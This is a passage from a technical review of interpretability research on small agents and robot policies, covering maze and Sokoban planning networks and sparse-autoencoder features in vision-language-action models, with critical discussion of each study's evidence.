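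The cell may also contain different things at different times, such as the cube, a gripper or both. A success rate doesn't show whether the arm missed the cube, dropped it or failed to pass it on. Scoring each stage of the masked episodes separately, as the original ACT paper did for normal ones, would show where the failures begin. Researchers could also cover the cell during only one of these stages. The timing would need care, because one masked image can affect a chunk of 100 actions, which covers the next two seconds of movement.

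As in any occlusion test, the unfamiliar mask may have caused some of the failures. Covering other cells of the same size would show whether a mask anywhere in the image causes failures. A more informative test would replace the cell with the same part of an image from another episode, in which the cube is in a slightly different place within the cell. The patch would then look like a normal part of the image. If the gripper goes to the cube's position in the patch instead of its real position, ACT is using the cube's apparent position to guide its reach.

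## Probes and interventions in maze and Sokoban agents

Researchers have examined two small agents, one that navigates mazes and one that plays Sokoban, more closely than any policy described so far. Both act in simulated grids and have no physical body. Each move takes the agent one square up, down, left or right, unless something blocks it. The grids have no continuous motion and no contact forces, so a box cannot slip or tip over. They also have no sensor noise, so the network always receives an exact picture of the board.

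Claims about an agent's plan are easier to test on a grid, because researchers can compare the claimed route with the real one square by square. The maze and Sokoban agents also both use convolutional networks, which arrange many of their activations in grids, called channels, that match the board. A high value at one position in a channel is often related to what is happening at the matching square. This correspondence is not guaranteed in a transformer like ACT.

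### The maze network

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

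Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or from the decision square.

They then turned to a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the two sets of activations:

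$$v = h(\text{maze, cheese, start}) - h(\text{maze, no cheese, start})$$

Subtracting $v$ from the layer's activations substantially lowered the probability that the agent turned towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding $v$ had no effect.

At the starting square, subtracting $v$ turns the activations with cheese into exactly the activations without cheese, so the later layers must produce the same output as if the cheese were gone. The test is therefore informative only at other squares, where the activations are different but $v$ is the same. In two example mazes, the agent behaved everywhere as if there were no cheese. In a third (seed 7) it did not, so "hiding the cheese" is only an approximate description of the subtraction's effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first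 maze.

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues first looked for channels that changed when they moved the cheese, and picked 11 of the 128 by eye. In one of these, channel 55, they set the activation at the position matching a chosen square to +5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

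They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the chosen square. If the three moves on a route have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the score is an average per move, it can be high even when the agent is unlikely to complete a long route. If every move on a 20-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole route less than once in 1,000 attempts.

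Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the 11 channels don't capture. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues patched in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right.

Patching also tested what the 11 channels carry. Across 200 mazes, replacing their activations with those from a maze with cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move still changed in 11% of cases. That figure should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's position.

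A control with other channels makes this problem look larger. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Patching 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. About 70% of the chosen channels' effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves.

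### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The maze study shows that the network uses the cheese channels, but not how it turns them into a route. Work on Sokoban has come closer to explaining a whole algorithm. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and researchers most often use a version with four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

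The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The standard version has three layers with 32 channels each, so it stores 96 numbers per square in its hidden state and another 96 in a second memory called the cell state. Each update to a square draws mainly on the 3 by 3 patch around it, together with the image of the board and a summary of the whole grid. The network is called DRC(3,3) because its three layers run three times, or for three "ticks", before every move. It has 1.29 million parameters.

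The DRC agent learns from reward alone and has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, but its behaviour suggests planning. Making it stay still for the first six steps of a level raises the share of medium-difficulty levels it solves by 4.7 percentage points.

### Reading a plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. They labeled every square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended.

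Bush and colleagues' linear probes take as input the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for one square. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the five labels. These probes scored far higher than probes on the raw board for both concepts and in all three layers. Widening the input to a 3 by 3 patch helped the raw-board probes a lot but the cell-state probes very little, so the network seems to keep the information about a square at the matching position in the cell state.

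Even the wider baseline uses only nine squares, whereas the memory for one square can contain information from the whole board, so some of the gap could come from the architecture. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the scores rose during training while the architecture stayed the same. Bush and colleagues measured this by refitting the probes after every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The comparison is not exact, because the agent's behaviour, and therefore the labels, also changed over this period.

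The probes' outputs formed connected routes when drawn on the board. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. Bush and colleagues describe this as a form of bidirectional search. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, the probes' scores rose over those ticks.

A behavioural test supports this picture. In some handmade levels, pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor that the agent has to enter later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the route grows back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

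Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the agent's route. They built levels with a short and a long route to the goal, and added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from randomly initialised probes.

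| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every case, but the random ones also succeeded surprisingly often, probably because each level had only two routes, so almost any disturbance along the short route could send the agent down the other. The random results also varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five probes. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs.

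Another of their tests is harder to explain as mere disturbance of the network, because the interventions made the agent play better. Without intervention, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor that it could block by mistake. With the right probe vectors, it solved levels that it otherwise failed. The results varied by layer. In layer 2, vectors for the agent's route worked very well, but vectors for the box's route did no better than random ones.

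### Testing the plan on standard levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, worked on the same question at about the same time. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, can predict the action $a_k$ from the current activations $z_t$ and the later state of the game $s_k$:

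$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

Second, changing $z_t$ changes the later actions in the way $m$ predicts. This definition covers only having a plan. "Search" here refers only to a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) objected that most of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels do not require long-term planning. They tested their own DRC(3,3) network on the hard levels of a standard collection instead. They also used a more precise edit. If $p$ is the probe's direction for "up", the edit is

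$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for "up" to $\alpha$. If the score is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit raises it by 26. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes. The scores for all other directions are set to zero.

The researchers trained probes for the same two concepts, and for which box and which target the agent would use next.

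| Probe | F1 score | Actions changed as intended, average | Actions changed as intended, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The averages come from about 24,000 data points. The best-case figures come from 8,000 and use an easier standard. For the box probe, a data point counts as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping the box. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this standard because the edits often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box.

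The next-box probe shows that decoding a feature does not prove the agent uses it. Its F1 score was slightly higher than the agent-direction probe's, but editing activations along it changed the agent's action as intended only 5.5% of the time.

Vectors for the agent's own route worked better than those for boxes in Bush and colleagues' levels but hardly worked at all in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, probably because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route at every step, in levels where the agent could walk freely. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and included steps at which the agent was about to push a box. Both results make sense if the network bases its next move on the box's route while pushing and on the agent's route while walking.

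Taufeeque and colleagues also explained an odd habit of the agent. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses points with each step. During these circles, the F1 score of the box probe rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. Holding the agent still for six steps before letting it move removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to circle because this gives the network more updates before it has to commit to a push. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, so the network may not represent the habit as such, even though it serves a purpose.

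They compared two other networks. DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick per move, gave a box-probe F1 score of 72.3%, and its plans were less accurate far ahead. It also benefited from waiting and walked in circles. A ResNet, which has no memory, scored 84.5% but had to recompute its plan at every step, and the plan became more accurate only through the early and middle layers. For these two networks, they report how well the probes predicted actions but did not report any interventions. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in DRC agents with one layer and nine ticks, and with nine layers and one tick.

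### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the same DRC(3,3) network that the 2024 study had probed. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by eye and found that they could read most of the plan without a probe. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will later move right.

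| Group of channels | Number | What a high value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, copied to all squares | 4 | The agent's next move |
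| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups are the "path channels". Some mostly carry moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others carry moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the second push while the short-term channel holds the first. Once the agent has made the first push, the second moves into its own short-term channel.

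To test the grouping, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute their values from a single observation. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting the channels to zero throughout. Erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

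They next edited channels to make the agent take a different move, using 10,000 steps of play. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 53.2% with the agent-movement channels. It worked 99.7% of the time with the four channels that copy the next action to every square, but these feed the final layers that choose the move, so their high success rate is weak evidence about planning.

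The researchers compare these figures with the best-case results for the earlier probes, 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. They conclude that probes find predictive but not causal representations, because a probe also puts weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion fits the results for the agent's route well. For boxes, however, the gap is less than four percentage points and the error ranges overlap, so the earlier probe controlled behaviour nearly as well as the channels did.

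### How the network builds a route

Individual channels encode parts of the plan, so the weights between them show how one part affects another. These weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how one channel's values around a square affect another channel's next value at that square.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealised version of the network, the process goes as follows.

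1. Kernels that read the image of the board activate the "box right" channel at square 1, next to the start of the route, and at square 6, just before the target.
2. A forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, so square 2 becomes active. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, so square 5 becomes active.
3. At the next update, squares 3 and 4 become active and the two halves meet.

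Other kernels handle turns by passing activation between directions, for example from "box down" to "box right". Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. At walls and targets, negative contributions stop the route from growing.

The same kernels can also remove a bad route. If the route runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative there, and the kernel that normally extends routes in the opposite direction carries the negative value back along the squares already marked. This weakens the dead end until an alternative can take over. In one large level, a route extending backward from the target ran into a wall, faded back to an earlier junction and continued along the other branch. When the researchers forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network marked a route through the wall.

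They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as settling conflicts between routes, but about half of the short-term cases remain unexplained. The test measured activations, not whether the agent solved the level.

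Two routes conflict when they start from the same box. The short-term channels for different directions subtract from one another at each square, so a small lead grows. For example, if each update doubled a channel's value and subtracted the other's, starting values of 0.50 for "down" and 0.48 for "right" would become 0.52 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.40, then 0.76 and 0.22. The researchers tested this in a level with two equally good routes, where one route normally disappeared within two steps. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

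The agent loses points for each step and usually takes short routes. If this account is right and routes grow until they connect, the agent favors the short one only because it usually connects first. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill. The agent took the longer one. When the researchers left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, the agent took the short one.

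The account also explained a known failure. The network could solve a type of zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares, no matter how long it waited, because activation in the path channels faded as routes grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25 squares, but larger factors could leave the network stuck on a wrong route with chaotic activations.

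### How much of the agent's behaviour this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle slightly can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. The account also leaves 21 channels unlabelled. When the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 48.0% for combined-path channels and 40.2% for unlabelled ones, so the unlabelled channels may also carry part of the plan.

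They do not report running the described algorithm on its own and counting how often it picks the same moves as the network. This would resemble the replacement test that Cammarata's group ran for curve detectors, and it would quantify the listed gaps. For now, the interventions show that the mechanisms exist and matter, but not what share of the agent's moves they determine.

Whether the mechanism amounts to search depends on the definition. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because it found no value attached to each plan and no mechanism for choosing between plans. The 2025 study found a mechanism for choosing and compares the activations to a value function. It also presents the agent as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. But the network does not seem to compare routes by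 length, which determines how many points the agent loses. Routes compete within the network, and obstacles weaken the ones that fail. This is more than a fixed set of reflexes, but it does not meet the 2024 definition if "evaluating predicted outcomes" means estimating what each plan is worth.

### Sparse autoencoders and single channels

The 2024 study also trained top-k SAEs on the hidden state of each layer, treating the 32 channel values at each square as one input. The SAEs had 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer had channels. The researchers kept the SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and looked for features they could interpret. Every interpretable feature they found matched a single channel that carried the same information.

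| Concept | Single channel, F1 | SAE feature, F1 | Linear probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| Target square | 97.8% | 98.0% | not reported |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8% | 90.7% | not reported |
| Solved target | 93.0% | 91.6% | not reported |

For the agent's next move, SAE features scored 5.9 percentage points lower than channels on average. A probe combining all the channels did about as well as the best single channel. These concepts had little superposition for an SAE to separate.

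More importantly, the researchers report features for three kinds of square and four next moves, but none for the future route of a box, even though the last layer, where they found these features, contains several channels for such routes. They chose features by inspection and did not test any by intervention, so they may have missed an SAE feature for routes. Still, anyone who relied on the reported features would have known where the targets were and what the agent would do next, but not that it had a plan.

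### What the weights confirmed

The Sokoban work is a rare chance to compare probe results with a later account of the mechanism.

| Claim based on probes | What the channels and weights showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores box routes square by square | Twenty channels mark future pushes, each in one direction | Confirmed, in a simpler form |
| Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets | Separate kernels extend routes in each direction | Confirmed and explained |
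| The network drops routes that turn out to be impossible | Negative values spread back from obstacles | Refined, with weaker evidence for short-term channels |
| The agent's own route has little influence on its moves | Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time | Corrected |
| There is no sign of several plans at once | Rival routes stay active until one suppresses the other | Missed |
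| Each square has one future push | A long-term channel can hold a second push | Missed |

The last two rows show how the design of a probe limits what it can find. Both probe studies labelled each square with only the next push, so their probes could not have found a second push stored for later, even with more data. A probe that reports only the most likely direction also hides the second most likely one. Bush and colleagues saw routes change over time, but their pictures could not show two directions active at the same square.

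The studies are not fully independent. The 2025 study analysed the network that the 2024 study had trained, and four people worked on both. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also co-wrote Bush and colleagues' paper. When the team labelled the channels by hand, they already knew what the probes had found and which kinds of pattern to look for. They also checked the labels against the same future moves that the probes had learned to predict.

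Even so, the later evidence adds to the earlier work. Nobody fitted the kernels to the probe results, and the test with the longer route could easily have failed. Bush and colleagues also trained their own agent, with a different encoding of the board, so the evidence that routes grow from both ends comes from two separately trained networks.

The 2025 study adds four training runs, in which a program labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves. On the original network, the program's choice of box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 score of 73.7%. All the new networks had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the same pattern of rival directions suppressing one another. This is good evidence that DRC(3,3) agents tend to learn the same mechanism, but weaker evidence that the researchers interpreted it correctly, because they applied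 the same definitions to every network. A stricter test would be to have a group that has not seen the earlier results work out what the channels of a new DRC agent do.

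## Sparse features and probes in manipulation policies

In the Sokoban network, researchers could read much of the plan from single channels laid out like the board. Policies for robot arms usually have no such layout, so researchers search their activations for useful directions with SAEs, probes and other methods. In a full test, they name a feature or direction, change it while the policy runs, and measure what the arm does.

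Few of these tests use small policies. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, π0.5 and its relative π0-FAST have about 3 billion each, LingBot-VLA 2.0 has a 4-billion-parameter backbone, and Magma contains an 8-billion-parameter language model. The exception is Octo-Base, a diffusion policy with about 93 million parameters.

### A reward built from SAE features

Octo-Base starts each chunk of actions from random noise, so it can produce several candidate chunks for the same camera image. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* uses this to test whether SAE features can guide a policy without retraining it. The researchers found that the features varied with the task and its phase, and that some were associated with success in a small pilot. They turned features into a reward and had the simulated robot carry out the candidate chunk with the highest reward. The chosen chunks had a much higher reward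 than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

| How the robot's actions were chosen | Successes on four seeds |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler | 3 |
| Highest reward from SAE features | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| Random chunk | 1 |

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. Suppose a feature is active whenever the gripper is just above the bowl. Every successful episode passes through that position, so the feature predicts success. But a robot that chooses its actions to keep the feature active may hover above the bowl and never close the gripper.

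Four seeds are too few to show whether this happened. With one success in four attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 1% to 81%. Even if the SAE reward had doubled the success rate from 25% to 50%, four attempts would have had a 31% chance of producing at most one success. Reliably detecting that doubling would take about 60 episodes per method.

The choice of seeds limits the test further, because Octo's normal procedure succeeded on all four and no other method could have beaten it. The random-chunk result is odd, because picking a candidate at random should work as well on average as the researchers' own sampler if both draw from the same distribution. The drop from three successes to one must be due either to chance or to a difference in how the researchers generated the candidates.

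The experiment also never changed Octo's activations, so it tested whether the features make a good reward but not whether the network uses them. Researchers could test whether the network uses a feature by holding it at a high value during rollouts, which would also work on ACT. The reward test would be harder to transfer, because ACT produces only one action chunk for each observation when its style variable is set to zero.

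### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. One version had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and the other on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots. A transformer holds a separate vector for each token, such as an image patch or a word. Swann and colleagues averaged these vectors at each time step and trained the SAEs on the averages.

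They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and judged that 95 followed a recognisable event or visual state. They then asked how many features were general, such as one that responds to grasping any object, and how many were memorised, meaning that they respond to one scene or a few very similar episodes. They used four measurements:

- $c$, the share of episodes in which the feature comes on at least once
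- $o$, the average number of times it switches on in those episodes
- $a$, its average peak strength in those episodes
- $r$, how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode

A classifier fitted to 30 hand-labelled features combined them. For LIBERO, it was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

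| Policy and fine-tuning data | Features | General | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These shares depend heavily on the formula. One π0.5 feature activated at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, while the arm was in its home position. Swann and colleagues consider it general, but its measurements ($o=1$, $c=0.732$, $a=0.037$, $r=0.127$) give it a 0.27 probability of being general, so the classifier classifies it as memorised. Even if it activated once in every episode, its probability would be 0.37. The DROID classifier has different weights and would assign the same measurements a probability of 0.64, which would classify the feature as general. Some of the gap between LIBERO and DROID may therefore come from the classifiers. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they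 probably undercount general features.

The LIBERO classifier labelled all 30 features correctly in leave-one-out cross-validation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had excluded ambiguous features and had assigned the correct labels using some of the same measurements the classifier uses.

Swann and colleagues also steered π0.5 by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to every token. One feature, F128, normally activates when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they steered with it in three tasks, the arm went to the object and hovered there instead of picking it up. Another feature, F1902, activates while the arm carries an object to its goal. Steering with it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, once pushing a basket out of the way.

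Random damage would be unlikely to produce effects that match the features' names as these two do. However, Swann and colleagues do not report how often each effect occurred or how random directions of the same size affected these tasks. They also found that many features with clear activity patterns had little effect or unpredictable effects. The hovering arm illustrates the risk in the Octo experiment, since a feature that marks a necessary stage of a task can still prevent success when it stays on.

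### Features chosen by physical events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features without having a person inspect each one. They reduced the gripper's path in each rollout to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the whole path. These points often mark a change in the movement, such as the arm reaching an object. The researchers grouped similar points across episodes into events, then ranked features by how sharply their activity rose, fell or peaked around those events. The method would miss an object slipping out of the gripper if the slip didn't change the gripper's path.

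They then set one feature at a time to zero throughout each rollout. For comparison, they did the same with the features that had the highest average activation and with random live features (those that activated at least once). The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, with ranges covering four layers.

| Part of the policy | Normal success | Event-ranked features | Highest average activation | Random live features |
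|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, backbone | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, zeroing the features ranked highest by events did more harm than zeroing strong features. In π0.5's action expert, which generates the movements, zeroing strong features did at least as much harm, so ranking by events had no advantage by this measure. Zeroing a strong feature also removes a larger part of the activation, which could explain much of the difference from random features.

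Success rates can miss smaller effects. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 7.2 cm higher and still completed the task in all 20 trials. Another feature, drawn from the random sample rather than the event ranking, raised the lift by 6.1 cm. These two were selected as the best of 12 features, and such selection tends to exaggerate effects. In a later test with a different feature and 30 new starting positions, the increase was 0.9 cm.

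Zeroing a feature throughout a rollout can also exaggerate its importance at any one moment. In tests from starting positions where π0.5 normally succeeded, its success rate was 16.7% when features were suppressed for the whole rollout, and 71.1% when the same features were suppressed only during the 30 steps before the task would normally finish. Suppressing random features during those 30 steps gave a success rate of 91.7%.

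Jin and colleagues then tested whether features selected for an event in one task matter mainly in that task. They took the top feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it in the event's own task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points in the event's own task and 17.3 in the other. π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. These figures come from a rerun that corrected an error in how the original OpenVLA test matched tasks, and the correction did not change the conclusion.

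They infer that many of the features serve movements that tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. But general damage to the policy would produce the same pattern. Scoring each stage of a task separately would help distinguish these explanations, because suppressing a grasping feature should leave the reach intact.

Their work also shows why researchers should check SAEs by running the robot. At OpenVLA's layer 16, an SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet replacing the activations with its reconstruction reduced success from 68% to zero. OpenVLA selects each part of an action from 256 possible values, so a small reconstruction error can change the selected value, and such errors add up during a rollout. To avoid this problem in the feature tests, Jin and colleagues added only the change due to the edited feature to the original activation.

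### Names that have to hold on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND. Before looking at any activations, they listed possible names for features. These were state concepts, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if it matches one of these concepts with at least 90% precision and at least 5% recall, and does so again on held-out episodes.

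In each group of LIBERO tasks, between 28 and 59 OpenVLA features kept the same labels when the robot started from new positions. No single neuron did, nor did any feature from an untrained copy of OpenVLA. The difference between trained and untrained networks is clearer here than in the large language models Heap and colleagues studied, where features from trained and random networks scored about equally well.

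The 5% standard is so low that a feature called "gripper near the bowl" could be off for 95% of the time the gripper is there. The feature being off may therefore be only weak evidence that the gripper is elsewhere. This is a problem for diagnosing failures like the early-closing gripper, since that explanation relied on the feature being off. Several features with the same name can cover more cases together, but the diagnoses were still often wrong. A language model given MIND's record identified the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the stages missing from their list of concepts.

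The steering results were much better. Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest recorded value, on tasks not used to train the SAE or name features. They measured the share of steps on which the arm's action had the intended direction. In twelve of fourteen tests, that share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. The table shows three of those twelve and the two weaker results.

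| Group of tasks and movement | No clamp | One SAE feature | Random direction | Direction fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Goal, sideways (+y) | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

This is strong evidence that single features can control the direction of OpenVLA's movements. The fourteen tests cover only seven different movements, because some appear in more than one group of tasks. The decision concepts also describe the policy's next action, so these features are close to its output. Ahmed and colleagues did not clamp state features such as "bowl grasped", so whether the policy uses them remains untested.

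On π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06, whereas clamping random features raised it to 0.48. Probes fitted to the labels showed the same reversal, so both methods had found directions that predict a movement but reduce it when used for steering. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

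The denoising process might explain this. A feature could track movement already present in the partly denoised chunk. If clamping the feature exaggerates that movement, the network may correct in the opposite direction. Clamping only during the first denoising pass, which starts from pure noise, would test this.

### The dispute over memorised features

Ahmed and colleagues object to the finding that most VLA features are memorised. They attribute it to the earlier method, which averaged over tokens and had a person name features after looking at the episodes where they fire.

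The objection to averaging is plausible. π0.5 receives 768 image patches at each step. If a feature responds to a bowl that covers four of them, averaging reduces its signal to about 0.5% of its strength. The averaged activation may mostly reflect the whole scene, which could make the SAE's features look memorised.

The disputed percentages depend less on how people name features. People labelled 30 features to train each classifier, and the classifiers then used the four measurements to sort the thousands of others.

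Neither MIND's counts nor those of Swann and colleagues suggest that general features are common in OpenVLA. The 28 to 59 OpenVLA features that kept their names in MIND are less than 0.4% of each SAE's 16,384 features. Swann and colleagues classified about 0.4% of OpenVLA features as general. The two figures measure different things, because a general feature gets no name in MIND if its concept is not on the list.

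MIND named far more features in π0.5, and its failure monitor uses 4,425 of them. But the held-out episodes for π0.5 changed only object positions within familiar tasks. On a physical robot, thousands of random directions also passed the naming test for concepts that apply to every action token at once, such as an open hand. The number of named features alone is therefore weak evidence.

Swann and colleagues tried SAEs that kept words separate, and found fewer than ten general features per layer. These SAEs still averaged all the patches from each camera, so the result does not answer the objection.

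The two studies also used different layers, types of SAE and numbers of features. One recorded activations on demonstrations and the other on the policies' own rollouts. A fair comparison would train two SAEs of the same type and size on the same layer of one policy, using the same episodes, with one SAE trained on averaged activations and the other on each token separately. It would then apply both the four-measurement classifier and MIND's naming test to each SAE. If averaging is the problem, the separate-token SAE should have more general features by both tests. If the number of general features depends mainly on the test, the two groups are using different definitions of "general".

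They should also test what the features do. Suppressing a feature memorised from one scene should harm the policy in that scene but not in others. Jin and colleagues' test on original and different tasks has the right design, but they applied it to features chosen for events, not to those classified as memorised.

Researchers could also use a small policy to check a measure of memorisation against a known answer. They could train one copy on a few demonstrations repeated many times and another on the same total number of varied demonstrations. A good measure should detect more memorised features in the first copy.

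### Directions from words and probes

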